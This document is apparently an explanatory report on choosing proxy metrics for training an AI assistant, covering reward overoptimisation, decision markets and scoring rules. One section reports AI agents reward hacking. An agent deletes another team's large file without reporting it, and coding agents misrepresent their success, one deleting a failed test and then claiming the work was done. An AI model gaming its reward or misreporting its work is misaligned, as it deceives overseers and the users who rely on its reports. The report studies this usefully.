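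The amount of data also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the Gao experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a ceiling on the possible gain:

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly: if p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 percent. The experiments agreed well with the theory. For the smallest proxies, a curve in the square root of log M explained 99 percent of the variation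 in the peak gain, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M.

Both sets of experiments are limited as evidence about the company's panel because they use one model in place of human judgement, so they cannot detect labels that misrepresent what people want. Aouad and colleagues also simulated strong optimisation by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed pool, and they left tests with human preferences and further training to later work. The general shape of the curves seems well supported, but the company should not use their coefficients.

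High average agreement can also hide a specific weakness that training will exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that used a trick to look good. On average, the models scored the good answer higher between 68 and 84 percent of the time. But when the trick was to remove hedging, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 percent of the time. Training an assistant against that model would strongly reward it for sounding certain.

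### Current models and reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of exploitation by an AI system reward hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines it as any behaviour that increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the metric deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Current models work as agents that can run programs and edit files, so they sometimes have access to whatever produces their score.

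The AI safety company Gray Swan has tested 20 models for such behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, each repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

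So a metric that works for one model may fail for another, and the most capable models don't necessarily cheat the most. The low rates are encouraging, but they come from finished products on ordinary tasks, so they don't show what would happen if a company trained one of these models hard on a new metric with a loophole. A comparison between two related models gives more direct evidence. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 percent, while DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning, had 0.6 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models and warns against combining rates from different tests, since the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Even so, the comparison fits the idea that stronger optimisation makes models look harder for exploits.

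Reward hacking also occurs outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A support assistant that did the same would tell customers their problem was solved when it was not. Their ratings right after the chat would go up, while the seven-day measure would detect the failure at least when customers wrote back to complain. This is one way metric A could fall behind B under heavy training despite its better correlation.

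### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Large technology companies have a statistical method for choosing proxies that improves on comparing correlations across conversations. They constantly run A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random subset of users and compare those users with the rest. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) use the results of past tests to find the short-term metric, or weighted mix of metrics, that best predicts a change's effect on a long-term outcome.

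The method compares the effects of changes to the assistant. Part of the company's 0.8 correlation might exist because easy questions lead to high ratings and high panel marks whatever the assistant does. Training cannot make customers' questions easier, so that part of the correlation is useless for choosing a target. In an A/B test, both groups ask equally easy questions on average, so comparing them isolates the effect of the change.

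Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

r / √(1 + noise/signal)

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, "signal" is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments, and "noise" is the variance of the measurement error in the new experiment. Suppose, in another invented case, that r is 0.9 for the seven-day measure and 0.5 for user ratings, and that in a small test the noise is eight times the signal for the first and equal to it for the second. The qualities are 0.30 and 0.35, so ratings are the better proxy. With a hundred times as many users, the noise shrinks a hundredfold, and the qualities become 0.87 and 0.50. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

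For each past test, the method needs the measured effects on every candidate metric and on the long-term outcome, with estimates of their errors. These errors are often correlated. If one group contains more contented users by chance, its ratings and renewals will both look better even when the change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore fit a model that separates true effects from shared noise. They applied it to 307 tests from a recommendation system, most of them with millions of users. Their weighted mix of three metrics reached a quality of 0.30, against 0.28 for an earlier way of mixing them and 0.26 for the best single metric. The improvement is modest, and few AI developers could collect as much data if each experiment meant training an assistant and waiting six months for the panel.

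The method also assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues caution that it may do badly where conditions change. Strong optimisation is one such change. Engineers propose most product changes for their own reasons, and each one moves the metric a little, whereas training searches for whatever moves the metric most. Suppose all the company's past experiments had amounted to picking the best of 4 answers. The record would accurately show A slightly ahead of B, but the company would still end up at 55 if it then picked from 10,000.

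The company can reduce this risk by training trial copies at several strengths and fitting a curve, as Gao and colleagues did when they extrapolated from 1,000 answers to 60,000. But trials at low strength can't rule out a loophole that the assistant discovers only later. In a market on the panel score after full training, traders could also use the past experiments and the trial curves. An engineer who knew of such a loophole could profit by betting against the other traders.

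## Why conditional prices can mistake selection for causation

Conditional prices can rank the metrics in the wrong order even when the traders are well informed and the company writes its contracts carefully, so that each one pays the panel's score after full training on a named metric. A trader's bet stands only if the company adopts the metric, and the company may adopt it because of something she does not know. She therefore has to estimate what the company would have learned if it made that choice, and the price reflects this estimate as well as her opinion of the metric.

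### A board that knows more than the traders

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson explains this bias with the example of a company that might dismiss its chief executive. He plots the company's stock value if the board dismisses the executive against its value if the board does not. Traders know only that the true pair of values lies inside an oval, with every point equally likely. The board knows the exact point and takes the better option. Traders in the dismissal market therefore average over only the part of the oval where dismissal is better, and traders in the other market average over the rest. Hanson calls the resulting pair of prices the "apparent center". In his figure, it lies where keeping the executive is better, although the true centre of the oval lies where dismissal is better.

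Suppose, in a simpler case, that the stock will be worth $102 if the board dismisses the executive. If the executive stays, it will be worth $120 or $80 with equal probability, which averages $100. The board knows which value it would be and keeps the executive only if it is $120. The market conditional on keeping the executive will then trade at $120 and the dismissal market at $102. These prices suggest that keeping the executive adds $18 to the stock, but keeping the executive in every case would make it worth $2 less on average than dismissal would.

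This board chooses correctly every time and does not need the prices. The prices would mislead shareholders who lack the board's knowledge and want to know whether to demand a dismissal. Hanson also says he designed his figure as a worst case. He plots many other correlations between the two values and concludes that the bias rarely reverses the ranking. That conclusion depends on how close the options are. Sensible metrics for the same assistant may differ by only a few points, in which case a small bias is enough to reverse their ranking.

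The board's information can distort conditional prices even when it isn't about the options. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), imagines a trader who thinks Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk but has heard rumours that the chair of the board hates him and wants to ruin him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumours are probably true, and the chair may go on to damage Tesla in other ways. The trader should therefore expect a lower stock price if Musk is fired, even though she thinks the firing itself would help. A falling stock price might also cause the firing. A contract can exclude that possibility by specifying a firing next week and basing its payout on the stock price in six months, but the rumours would still distort the contract's price.

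### Confounding in an election market

The problem has been known for as long as the proposal. Hanson discussed it in his October 1999 talk and listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. In 2015, Anders_H, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, stated it more generally in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an invented example about the upcoming American election.

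Suppose voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. In four of them, Kim Jong-un keeps power. Each candidate wins in two of these and faces an attack in one. In the other three states, a rival overthrows Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins in one of these and Bush in two. An attack therefore occurs in one of Clinton's three states and one of Bush's four, so the market's conditional prices are 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush. But the attack would happen in the same two states whoever won, so the causal forecast is 2/7 for both candidates. The price is lower for Bush only because Kim's fall makes a Bush victory more likely and an attack impossible.

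Anders_H explained that the problem arises when, after people trade but before the decision, something happens that affects both the decision and the outcome. One remedy is a binding promise to choose by the market prices alone. Anders_H noted that this allows only one measure of success, since a government that also weighed something else would break the promise. The same would be true of the company. If its managers reserve the right to reject a metric for legal reasons, traders have to consider what a rejection would reveal.

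Anders_H's alternative is to run separate markets for each state of the confounder, the common cause of the decision and the outcome. One pair of markets would be conditional on Kim staying in power and another on his falling. For each decision, the causal forecast is the average of the prices across these states, weighted by the probability of each state. This works when there is one known confounder, but each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets. Five confounders and three metrics would require 96 markets, almost all of which would end up void.

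### Evidential and causal decision theory

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. This theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, whereas causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best outcome. The standard example of the difference is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is better news, because people who do so nearly always find the million. But your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both always gives you $1,000 more.

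The company may not have to take a side on Newcomb's problem, which philosophers still dispute, before it can trust a price. Hanson declined to take one, and maintained in his exchange with Dynomight only that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of "if". Dynomight asked repeatedly whether Hanson was claiming that prices would converge to causal forecasts, and Hanson answered that they would converge to the most profitable estimate.

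The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory probably matters less here than it seems. A commenter on *No futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (2025) pointed out that the two theories agree about everyday decisions, while conditional and causal prices can differ even there. The prices differ because the decision-maker knows something the traders don't. A board that knows the stock will be worth $80 under the present executive learns nothing more about the stock from its own decision, so both theories recommend dismissal. Traders who don't know this would learn something from the decision, and their prices reflect that. An evidential decision theorist on the board would therefore have no reason to copy the traders' ranking.

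### Two coins

Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional prices show only correlations. A common reply was that the problem would vanish if the decision simply followed the prices. The 2025 post answers with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is heads. Traders bet on each coin, and when the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and the market on the other coin is void.

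Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. Now suppose everyone learns before the markets close whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price rises to the top of its range, the organiser flips it, and a trader who bought at price x gains 1 − x. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser doesn't flip it, and the trader gets her money back. Her expected gain is 0.59(1 − x), which is positive at any price below $1. Coin B should therefore trade far above coin A until traders learn which kind of coin it is.

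Bolton Bailey ran this test on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money. The announcement was scheduled for 24 hours before the markets closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B's price up to 90 percent. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained. After the announcement, the prices matched the causal chances, and still did when the markets closed.

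A price of 90 percent makes sense if traders allowed for mistakes. Hanson's analysis of the test includes a chance α that the wrong coin has the higher price at the close even after the announcement. Coin B is then worth

0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α)

before the announcement. At an α of 0.14 this is about 90 cents. It falls to 59 cents only when α is one half, so that the choice has nothing to do with which kind of coin B is.

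Dynomight concluded that futarchy does not work in general, and that its defenders must state the extra assumptions under which it would. The Manifold newsletter agreed that the prices were misleading but compared the fault to gerrymandering, which is a reason to draw districts carefully, not to give up on elections. It listed three artificial features of the test: traders knew the exact odds, the truth about one option came out just before the market closed, and the market resolved itself.

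Only some of this makes the test unrepresentative. Traders can expect news without knowing the exact odds, and AI developers often run a pilot before committing. Suppose training on graders' marks would reliably lead to a panel score of 66. Training on the seven-day measure would lead to 75 if the assistant finds no loophole and 45 if it finds one, and the two are equally likely. The average is 60, so graders' marks are the better choice on present evidence. If the company is running a pilot that will expose any loophole before it decides, the price conditional on adopting the seven-day measure will be 75 during the pilot, because the company will drop the measure if a loophole appears. A manager who adopts the measure because of that price, before the pilot ends, will get 60 on average.

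The newsletter also suggests that a council pledged to follow the markets might do better than a market that resolves itself. This would help only if the council had no information of its own, since otherwise it would be in the same position as Hanson's board.

### No payout rule removes the bias

An exchange might try to correct the prices by paying traders differently. Dynomight offers a proof that no payout rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs. Let x be what a trader pays, y the final price, and z the outcome. The payout can be any function of these three numbers, except that the trader gets x back if y is below some threshold c.

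Suppose two traders, Ann and Ben, are betting on whether a coin will land heads, and their bets are refunded if the market price closes below a threshold. They agree that the price has a 50 percent chance of closing above the threshold, and that the coin would then have a 70 percent chance of landing heads. If the price closes below, Ann thinks the chance of heads would be 30 percent, and Ben thinks 10 percent. Ann's overall estimate is therefore 50 percent, and Ben's is 40. But they disagree only about the case in which both get a refund, so any payout rule gives them the same expected payment, and they will bid the same amount. At least one of them must therefore bid something other than their overall estimate.

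The proof requires the two traders to agree completely about the final price and the outcome above the threshold, because a payout rule can depend on more than the average outcome. Dynomight's original version required them to agree only about the average. A reader, Baram Sosis, was credited with the stronger condition.

This seems correct, but it doesn't show that a decision market will choose badly. Another reader objected that a second market, on the other option, would be open exactly when the first is void, and that the organiser only needs the prices to be in the right order. Dynomight replied that the proof can be extended to a threshold that varies, such as the price of the other coin. That answers the first objection but not the second. The two coins are better evidence on whether the prices will be in the right order. The proof also assumes that traders are uncertain whether the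 bet will stand. That uncertainty may be gone right before the market closes, and Dynomight accepted that a bidder who knows she is last should bid her true belief.

### How much the timing matters

So the bias depends on what people might learn between the trade and the decision. In the example with the coins, let r be the chance that the truth about coin B comes out during that time. If it doesn't come out, the organiser flips coin B because of its higher price. A buyer of coin B gets a refund only if the truth comes out and is bad, which has a chance of 0.41r. Coin B is therefore worth

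0.59 / (1 − 0.41r).

| Chance that the truth comes out before the decision | Price of coin B | Price of coin A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 cents | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents | 60 cents |
| 90% | 94 cents | 60 cents |
| 100% | $1.00 | 60 cents |

With no chance of news, coin B is worth 59 cents and the organiser correctly flips coin A. If the chance of news is even a little over 4 percent, coin B trades above coin A. Flipping coin B by mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point in this example, but the loss can be much larger. If coin B had a 45 percent chance of always landing heads and r were one half, it would trade at 62 cents. Whenever the truth failed to come out in time, the organiser would flip coin B, even though its chance of heads was 15 points lower than coin A's.

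Dynomight designed a second version of the test with r at one half. Every day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets resolve immediately, and if it is 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first, so traders never know whether more information will arrive before the choice. The bias can therefore last until the markets close, even if the organiser has promised to follow the prices.

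In his reply to Dynomight, Hanson agreed that it is a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of such prices. He calculated prices for both versions and found that coin B stays well above 59 cents in each. But he thinks real applications can avoid the sequence that both versions share, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides.

The simplest way is for the company to decide from the prices at a time everyone knows in advance. People in the company with relevant information should publish it or trade on it before then. In the pilot example, engineers who had seen the results would move the price for the seven-day measure to 75 or 45, and the company could then safely compare it with 66. Hanson would measure prices over a short period, since the price at a single instant is easy to disturb, and would pay more for information just before the period begins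 so that less arrives during it. The rule in his earlier example requires one price to stay ahead for 90 percent of a week, which leaves several days in which new information could arrive.

An organisation that doesn't know when it will want to decide can add "wait" as an option. Hanson suggests holding a decision market at each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the choices. A bet on flipping coin B today is then void if the organiser waits, so later news cannot make it more valuable, and it trades at 59 cents. If the truth about coin B is sure to come out eventually, waiting leads to certain heads 59 percent of the time and to coin A otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, so the organiser waits.

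For the company, the third option would be "finish the pilot first". This contract would have to pay the panel score of whatever metric the company adopts later, so traders would need to forecast how well the company will choose next time and how much harm the delay will do, as well as the effects of the metrics. But the manager could at least use the other two prices to answer the original question.

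Hanson has also proposed making some decisions at random, so that those choices do not depend on anyone's information, but this has its own drawbacks. He does not think theory will settle everything and hopes to run laboratory experiments on how to choose from a history of conditional prices. In January 2026 he added a link to what the blogger Scott Alexander thinks is a solution, but did not describe or endorse it.

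### When other traders supply the news

Even without a scheduled announcement, traders learn from one another. Suppose the organiser will flip a coin if its price closes above 50 cents, and a trader thinks it has a 40 percent chance of landing heads. Dynomight argues that the trader should be willing to pay more than 40 cents. If the price closes above 50 cents, people with better evidence have probably found that the coin favours heads, and if it closes below, she gets a refund.

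In a comment on the post, So8res replied that this works only for bids that don't cause the flip. Buying at 45 cents may be reasonable, but a trader who pushes the price from 49 to 51 cents can't treat the higher price as evidence that others have inspected the coin. So8res gave the example of a trader who does this by accident five minutes before the market closes and still thinks the coin has a 40 percent chance. She should sell. More generally, traders shouldn't bid an option into first place unless they believe it belongs there.

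Dynomight did not accept this as an answer to the two coins, and the original argument still holds before an announcement. A buyer can safely bid coin B into first place when she knows that others will lower its price if it turns out to be bad. So8res's argument is stronger near the close, when nobody else has time to correct her. By that argument, the winning price can be roughly right while the losing prices are too high, because bets on an option that is unlikely to win are nearly free. The company should then be careful about using the losing prices for anything else, such as deciding which metric to try next year.

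Dynomight worried that this would encourage everyone to wait until the last second, leaving little time for the price to combine what they know. Hanson's extra payments for early information might help, but how well they would work is an empirical question.

### The Bronze Bull

The examples so far involve news from outside the market, such as an announcement or a board's private knowledge. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, posted on LessWrong in January 2026, argues that a market can also create its own confounders, so basing the decision on its prices does not solve the problem. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare, but traders might believe that the market would approve such a waste only if the economy were strong. They would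 then expect welfare to be higher in cases where the bull is built, and the "approve" contract would trade above the "reject" contract.

The post gives a formula. Let G be the good state of the economy, and let W<sub>G</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> be welfare in the good and bad states without the policy. The policy changes welfare by τ<sub>G</sub> in the good state and by τ<sub>B</sub> in the bad one. If A means that the policy is adopted and R that it is not, the difference between the two conditional prices is

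(W<sub>G</sub> − W<sub>B</sub>) × [Pr(G | A) − Pr(G | R)] + τ<sub>B</sub> + (τ<sub>G</sub> − τ<sub>B</sub>) × Pr(G | A).

The first term is what the decision reveals about the economy, and the rest is the effect of the policy.

The same formula applies to metrics. Suppose traders think the company's engineering team is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong team will produce an assistant with a panel score of 80, and a weak team one with a score of 40. One candidate metric is expensive and time-consuming to collect, so using it lowers the score by 2 points for either team. Strong teams can spare the money and time more easily, so 70 percent of them adopt it, compared with 30 percent of weak teams.

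If the company adopts the metric, there is a 70 percent chance that its team is strong, and the expected score is 0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 38 = 66. If it doesn't, the expected score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52. The difference between the prices is

40 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 2 = +14,

while the causal effect is −2. A metric that lowered the score by as much as 15 points would still appear to be an improvement. And with a cost of 2 points, the sign would be wrong even if 53 percent of strong teams and 47 percent of weak teams adopted the metric.

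The error is largest when traders know least about the team. If they were already 90 percent sure that the team was strong, the gap would shrink from 14 points to about 4. The error can also make a helpful choice look harmful. The post gives the example of a bailout that would help the economy but that traders take as a sign of crisis. Similarly, if 30 percent of strong teams and 70 percent of weak teams adopted a metric that raised the score by 5 points, the metric would appear to lower it by 11. This could easily happen with a safety metric that developers adopt mainly after finding problems.

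There is little evidence from real markets. The post cites Ford, where employees in the mid-2000s bet on whether customers would like various car features. The bets were conditional on Ford testing the feature in market research. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The post interprets this as selection bias, because traders assumed that a silly-sounding feature must have some merit if Ford bothered to test it.

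They may have thought that, but selection bias alone would not make conditional prices wrong about the features Ford tested. In the teams example, a price of 66 is an accurate forecast for companies that adopt the metric. Traders at Ford must also have overestimated how much a test revealed, or something else went wrong. Ford later told the researchers that customers never saw some of the features, and that the exchange may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero. Because prices can be accurate for the cases that settle and still reflect selection bias, a good record on settled bets would not show that the company's prices are free of it.

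### Whether the correlation survives when price decides

The formula assumes that strong teams are more likely to adopt the metric. This is plausible if managers decide, since they know their teams. If the final price alone determines the decision, the 70 and 30 percent figures need another explanation, because a team's strength can then affect the decision only through the price.

The first case is a market in which everyone has the same information at the close. If they know that the team is strong, they know that the score will be 78 with the metric and 80 without it. Nobody should sell the "reject" contract for less than 80, because doing so loses money if the company rejects the metric and earns nothing if the bet is void. The "reject" contract therefore closes higher, and the company correctly rejects the metric. The same happens at prices of 38 and 40 if everyone knows that the team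 is weak, and at 58 and 60 if nobody knows which it is. The price difference equals the causal effect of −2 whatever the traders know, and the correlation no longer affects it.

In reply, the post calls beliefs like the one about the bull a "superstition" that sustains itself, because nobody can profit from correcting the price of a contract that will be void. Suppose everyone knows that the team is strong, but the "reject" contract is stuck at 52 out of habit while "adopt" trades at 78. Someone who buys a few "reject" contracts at 52 will just get her money back. This is a real weakness, but the superstition is less secure than the post suggests, because a trader with enough money to push "reject" past 78 would change the decision and collect 80 on contracts that cost her less. The superstition can last only if no trader has that much money, or if those who do don't notice the opportunity.

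Private information makes the problem harder to dismiss. Suppose only one trader knows that the team is strong, and the prices stand at 58 for "adopt" and 60 for "reject". Her information makes both contracts worth about 20 points more. But money in a void contract earns nothing, so she will prefer to trade in the market she expects to settle, as the post points out. If she expects the company to adopt the metric, she might buy only "adopt" contracts and push their price from 58 to 65. The harmful metric is then 5 points ahead, even though she has learned nothing about it.

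Other traders can see the price move, but they can't tell whether she knows something about the team or about the metric. "Reject" should also rise if her information is about the team, but stay at 60 if it is about the metric. Traders who think the two equally likely would raise "reject" by about half as much as "adopt" has risen, to 63 or 64, and the metric would still be adopted. So the post is wrong that basing the decision on the price never helps, but right that it isn't always enough. The risk is greatest when the outcome depends heavily on something that only a few traders know about and that is unrelated to the choice.

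The company can reduce this risk by giving traders the information that would otherwise be private, such as the team's past panel scores and its budget. It can also change the outcome that the contracts pay on. The first term of the formula is proportional to the difference between strong and weak teams, which is 40 points on the panel's score. If the contracts paid on the improvement over the company's previous assistant, that difference might be only 4 points. Even with the original adoption rates of 70 and 30 percent, the gap between the prices would then be 4 × 0.4 − 2 = −0.4, which has the right sign. The company could also use Anders_H's method and run separate markets for strong and weak teams. The prices would be 78 against 80 for strong teams and 38 against 40 for weak teams, but someone would have to decide afterwards which kind of team the company had.

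## Why forecasters may misreport when their forecasts decide

In the examples above, traders mostly bid what a contract was worth to them, and the prices misled the company because of what its choice would reveal. A trader may also gain by moving a price away from what she believes is right. Ordinary prediction markets can use payment rules that make such misreporting unprofitable, at least for someone who makes only one forecast. Those rules no longer ensure this when the forecasts determine which bets are cancelled.

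### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she reported and what then happened. A rule that always paid her $5 would give her no reason to lie, but no reason to be accurate either. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, she expects the highest payment only if she reports exactly what she believes. One example is the quadratic rule. If she reports a probability r for a yes-or-no event, she receives

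4r − 2r² − 1 if the event happens, and

1 − 2r² if it does not.

A forecaster who reports 70 percent earns 0.82 units if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q, reporting r instead lowers her expected payment by 2(r − q)², so she maximizes her expected payment only by reporting q.

Hanson extended such rules to groups. The market opens with a forecast, and each trader who changes it receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. She can't affect the old forecast's score, so she still does best by reporting her belief. If she moves the forecast from p to her belief q, she expects to earn 2(q − p)². The market thus pays traders for improving the forecast, and a trader who agrees with the current forecast earns nothing.

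When the sponsor adds up these payments, the scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, and it owes only the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. If the market opens at 50 percent, the sponsor owes at most 0.5 units, however many people trade. A computer program can also run such a market by selling contracts at prices that follow the rule, so that traders buy until the price matches their belief.

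### A profitable lie

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how basing a decision on forecasts undermines the incentive to report honestly. A manager wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give programmer A a 60 percent chance and programmer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 percent. If she reports them, the manager hires B and the market on A is void. She earns nothing, because she did not improve the forecast for B.

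Suppose she instead raises A to 70 percent and lowers B to 65. The manager then hires A, who is 10 percentage points less likely than B to finish on time. She expects to earn 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 units under the quadratic rule for her correction to A, and she loses nothing on her false forecast for B because that market is void.

The expert gains most if the manager hires the programmer whose market estimate is furthest off, even if that programmer is the worse choice. If she knew that A's real chance was only 10 percent, she could report that, push B down to 5 percent, and expect to earn 0.5 units when the manager hired A. Similarly, a trader who knew that user ratings were a far worse metric than market prices implied would profit most if the company adopted them.

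Other traders can sometimes stop her. Someone who believes in B can move its price back from 65 to 80 percent, get B hired, and expect to earn 0.045 units. A market with many informed traders is therefore safer than the example suggests. But those traders need time to respond before the market closes, and they may take her selling as a sign that she knows something bad about B.

A forecaster can also gain by steering the decision even when there is no earlier price to correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to provide extra care to a type of patient. These patients have a 90 percent chance of dying without the care and a 20 percent chance with it. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.82 if the hospital withholds the care and 0.68 if it provides it, because the outcome with care is less certain. A forecaster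 who cares only about her score will therefore claim that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90 percent. The hospital then withholds the care, and her forecast of what happens without it proves accurate.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this conflict formally in 2010. They studied a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest forecast, and proved that when a market supplies the forecasts, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best policy for every expert. With a single expert, the decision maker cannot even be sure of getting the best option if the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike, whether or not the decision maker wants them.

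### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues extended this result to other ways of choosing. They proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best policy if and only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen whatever the final forecasts are.

Full support is necessary for much the same reason as in Dynomight's proof about Ann and Ben. Suppose the final forecasts mean the company will certainly not adopt metric C, and two traders disagree only about C. One thinks training on C has a 30 percent chance of satisfying the panel, and the other thinks it has a 60 percent chance. The company will never see a verdict on C, so both traders expect the same payment from any report, and the same report is best for both. Their honest reports differ, so an honest report cannot be the single best one for each of them.

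To see why full support is enough, let d be the chance that the company adopts a particular metric, and let s be the score a trader's forecast for that metric would get in an ordinary prediction market. If the company adopts the metric, it pays her s/d for that forecast and nothing for her forecasts about the others. Her expected payment for the forecast is therefore d × (s/d) = s. The same is true for every metric, so she expects to earn exactly what she would from three separate prediction markets that all settle, where honesty is best.

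In the hiring example, suppose the manager hires the programmer with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. If the expert is honest, A has only a 10 percent chance of being hired, but the expert's reward for correcting A's forecast is multiplied by ten if A is hired, so the correction still earns her 0.02 units on average. If she falsely lowers B's forecast below A's, A's chance rises to 90 percent and the multiplier falls to 1.11, so the correction again earns her 0.02 units on average. But the false forecast for B loses her 0.045 units on average, because the manager may still hire B.

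*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is likely to pick, they will neglect the rest. He can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the marks for the graded question by its chance. Students don't need to know the chances in advance, as long as they trust him to use this method. Likewise, the company can look at the final forecasts before it sets the chance of choosing each metric.

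### The price of honesty

The company would want to adopt the best metric almost every time. Suppose it adopts the leading metric with probability 0.98 and each of the other two with probability 0.01. It then has to multiply the scores of forecasts about the leading metric by about 1.02 and those of forecasts about either of the others by 100.

If a unit of score is worth $1,000 and each market opens at 50 percent, the company could lose at most $500 on an ordinary prediction market. The table shows how this maximum loss grows as the company makes the other metrics less likely to be chosen.

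| Chance of the leading metric | Chance of each other metric | Multiplier for the others | Most the company might owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10 | $5,000 |
| 90% | 5% | 20 | $10,000 |
| 98% | 1% | 100 | $50,000 |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 1,000 | $500,000 |

The company's average payment does not grow, because the large payments become proportionally rarer. But the company must be able to afford the worst-case loss, which grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest using the budget to set the smallest chance. With $10,000 available, each metric needs a chance of at least $500/$10,000, or 5 percent, and the leading metric can have the remaining 85 percent as well.

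Traders face the same multiplier. A trader who moves a forecast from 50 to 90 percent and is wrong would normally lose $1,120. If the company adopts a metric that had a 1 percent chance of being chosen, she loses $112,000.

Selling contracts to traders can limit their losses to the purchase price. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), each contract pays one dollar divided by the chance that its option is chosen. A contract on a metric with a 1 percent chance would pay $100 if the company adopted the metric and the panel approved. A trader who puts the chance of approval at 70 percent expects the contract to pay 0.01 × 0.7 × $100 = 70 cents, so prices mean the same as before. However, she no longer gets a refund if the company adopts something else. The company also carries more of the risk, and it can't know its maximum loss in advance because traders may buy any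 number of contracts. This liability can't be eliminated, but Wang and Pfeiffer describe ways to shift it back to traders or to an outside insurer.

The company must also follow through when the lottery selects a metric that everyone now expects to do badly. Chen and colleagues concede that the manager in their example could not credibly do this, and would hire the faster programmer instead. If traders expect the company to ignore the lottery, they have the same reasons to lie as before. Some ways of randomising are easier to accept than others. Several researchers have also looked for designs in which the company can always take the best option, though each design has a drawback.

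### Paying only for a recommendation

The company could ask an expert to recommend one metric and forecast its result, and always follow the recommendation. It would then see how that metric performs, so no forecast would go untested. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* works out which payments give the expert an incentive to report honestly.

An ordinary scoring rule can reward an expert for recommending a bad metric. Suppose the best metric could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, while another metric is certain to fail. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast for the best metric has an expected score of 0.25, while an honest forecast for the failing metric scores 1, so the expert would recommend the failing metric to get the higher score.

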